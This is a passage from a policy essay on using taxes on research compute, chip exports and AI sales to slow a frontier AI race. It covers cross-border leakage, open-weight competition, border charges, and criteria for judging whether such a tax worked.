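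In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to a large exception, which exempts groups with US parent companies from the main rules that let other countries tax their profits worldwide. A country can still apply its own 15 percent minimum to profits that a US company earns there. The Congressional Research Service says the rules treat refundable research credits as grants, which may encourage other countries to offer their support in that form. Governments could then keep competing to attract research even as they cooperate on taxing profits.

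The minimum tax covers only profits, which is the bigger gap when the aim is to slow a race. A country with a 15 percent profit tax and no charge on compute complies fully and could still attract a lab's training runs. Countries would need a separate agreement to cover compute.

Countries have faced trade threats for trying to tax American technology companies based on where the companies' customers are. Several European countries have digital services taxes, which take a small percentage of large companies' revenue from local users. Canada planned a 3 percent version but dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that keep such taxes with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The chip limits would be especially serious for a country that wants to build its own AI.

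### Does it help that few countries do advanced research?

Naudé and Dimitri thought global coordination wasn't urgent because only a few countries do most of the advanced research. An article on the same proposal (World Economic Forum, 2019) goes further, suggesting that a single country or region, such as the EU, could in theory bear the costs and effort alone.

As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The United States could therefore tax every leading lab without any other country's agreement, which would affect far more of the race than one lab holding back alone. The EU could not do this because it has none of the leading labs.

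But a small number of countries mostly makes an agreement easier to reach. The agreement is still just as necessary, since a single untaxed country could continue the race. Its urgency depends on the size of the lead and of the tax. A country six months ahead could accept the three-month delay from a 20 percent cut in computing capacity and stay in front.

A tax that keeps slowing growth in computing capacity would use up a country's lead over its rival. If the doubling time goes from nine months to a year, the taxed country falls another three months behind its old path every year. A six-month lead would be gone after two years if the rival kept to the old pace. AI progress depends on more than computing capacity, but this gives a rough idea of how long one country could act alone before it needed the other to join.

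Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. A tax on American AI services gives some customers a reason to download a Chinese model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports the objection that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones. That is a serious problem for a tax on use. A tax on research compute raises the price of existing services less directly, so it would drive away fewer customers at first. If American models then improved more slowly, Chinese models would become more attractive.

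Free models that arrive a few months later also make being first less valuable. This weakens the race a little, unless those months give the leading lab an advantage that nobody can copy.

### Ways to limit leakage

One response is to tax AI where people buy it. If a British customer's payment is taxable whether the model runs in London, Texas or Shanghai, moving the data centre doesn't avoid the tax. The French tax on share purchases works in a similar way.

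Wossnig simulates a country, modelled on Britain, whose AI belongs to foreign companies. The companies charge a licence fee that starts at about an eighth of the country's output. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on compute or tokens largely fail to capture this fee. Only a charge at the source of the payment, such as a digital services tax or a withholding tax, captures it. In a country whose own residents own the AI companies, such as the United States, the income stays in the country and the main problem is that it belongs to a few people.

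These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Wossnig presents them as comparisons rather than forecasts. They also concern income, not the speed of research. A tax on sales still leaves a lab's research untaxed.

A border charge could target research done abroad. The EU already charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. An AI version would charge for the computing used to train a foreign model, so that a model trained in an untaxed country had no price advantage.

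Officials would need to know how much computing that was. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model that uses 50 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but only the developer knows how many tokens it used, and the formula leaves out failed experiments. Downloaded models also don't pass through customs. The government could charge cloud companies that host the model, but it would miss people who run it on their own machines.

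The most promising option for slowing research is probably a shared tax agreed among the countries that make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. South Korean companies provide much of the memory. If these countries collected the same tax when a chip left the factory, it would apply wherever the buyer built its data centre. The Netherlands and Japan set a partial precedent in 2023 when they joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

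China already has reason to make more of its own chips, and a higher price for foreign chips would speed that up. Like any chip tax, the charge would also fall on uses other than research. Taiwan and South Korea would want a share of the revenue, because they would lose sales. Still, four or five governments could set up the charge much faster than 130 could, and it wouldn't need a tax office in every country that hosts a data centre.

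### How to tell whether the tax worked

A government should decide how to judge the tax before collecting it. The most useful measure is the computing that each taxed company uses for capability research worldwide, in chip-hours per quarter. Companies would confidentially report their computing use, divided into capability research, safety work and serving customers, and auditors could check the totals against electricity bills and chip purchases. The government would also need to track research spending, the number and location of researchers, customer prices, and how far behind untaxed rivals are.

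These records should begin at least two years before the tax. Once a government announces a tax on chips, labs may buy next year's supply before it takes effect. Purchases would then jump before the tax and fall after it, so the tax would seem to work even if the labs bought just as many chips overall.

Choosing a comparison group is harder. Starting the tax on different dates for different companies, as happened with the US research rule, would give later starters an advantage in the race. Five frontier labs are also too few for the usual statistical methods. The government could instead compare the labs with developers just too small to owe the tax, and with other heavy users of computing, such as video services. If computing fell in all these groups, a chip or power shortage would be a more likely explanation than the tax. The OECD publishes estimates of the tax cost of research in 55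 countries and territories, which would help show whether another country had changed its taxes at the same time.

Comparing a company's taxed and untaxed sites is useful for finding leakage. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) proposes looking at a data centre operator's other sites to separate new activity from relocation, and combining patents, employment records and dated job advertisements to see where researchers go. But the same comparison can badly overstate the effect of a tax. Suppose the forecast without a tax is 200 units of research computing worldwide:

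| | Taxed labs at home | Taxed labs abroad | Untaxed rivals | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast without the tax** | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| **Research slows** | 80 | 50 | 50 | 180 |
| **Research moves abroad** | 80 | 70 | 50 | 200 |
| **Rivals expand** | 80 | 50 | 70 | 200 |

If the tax slows research, research at the labs' home sites falls 20 percent relative to their foreign sites. If research moves abroad instead, it falls 20 percent at the home sites and grows 40 percent at the foreign ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Comparing home and foreign sites therefore makes the tax look three times as effective when it has only moved research abroad.

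The law could say that the tax has failed if any of these is true after two years:

- the taxed labs' worldwide research computing is less than 10 percent below the forecast;
- more than half of the reduction at home has reappeared elsewhere, either at the labs' own foreign sites or at untaxed rivals;
- safety work has fallen by a larger percentage than capability research.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but a target much below 10 percent would be almost impossible to check, because even a 10 percent reduction equals a delay of about six weeks, which one late delivery of chips could cause. If the forecast is too uncertain to tell the difference, the government should report that it doesn't know whether the tax worked and keep measuring for another year before raising the rate.
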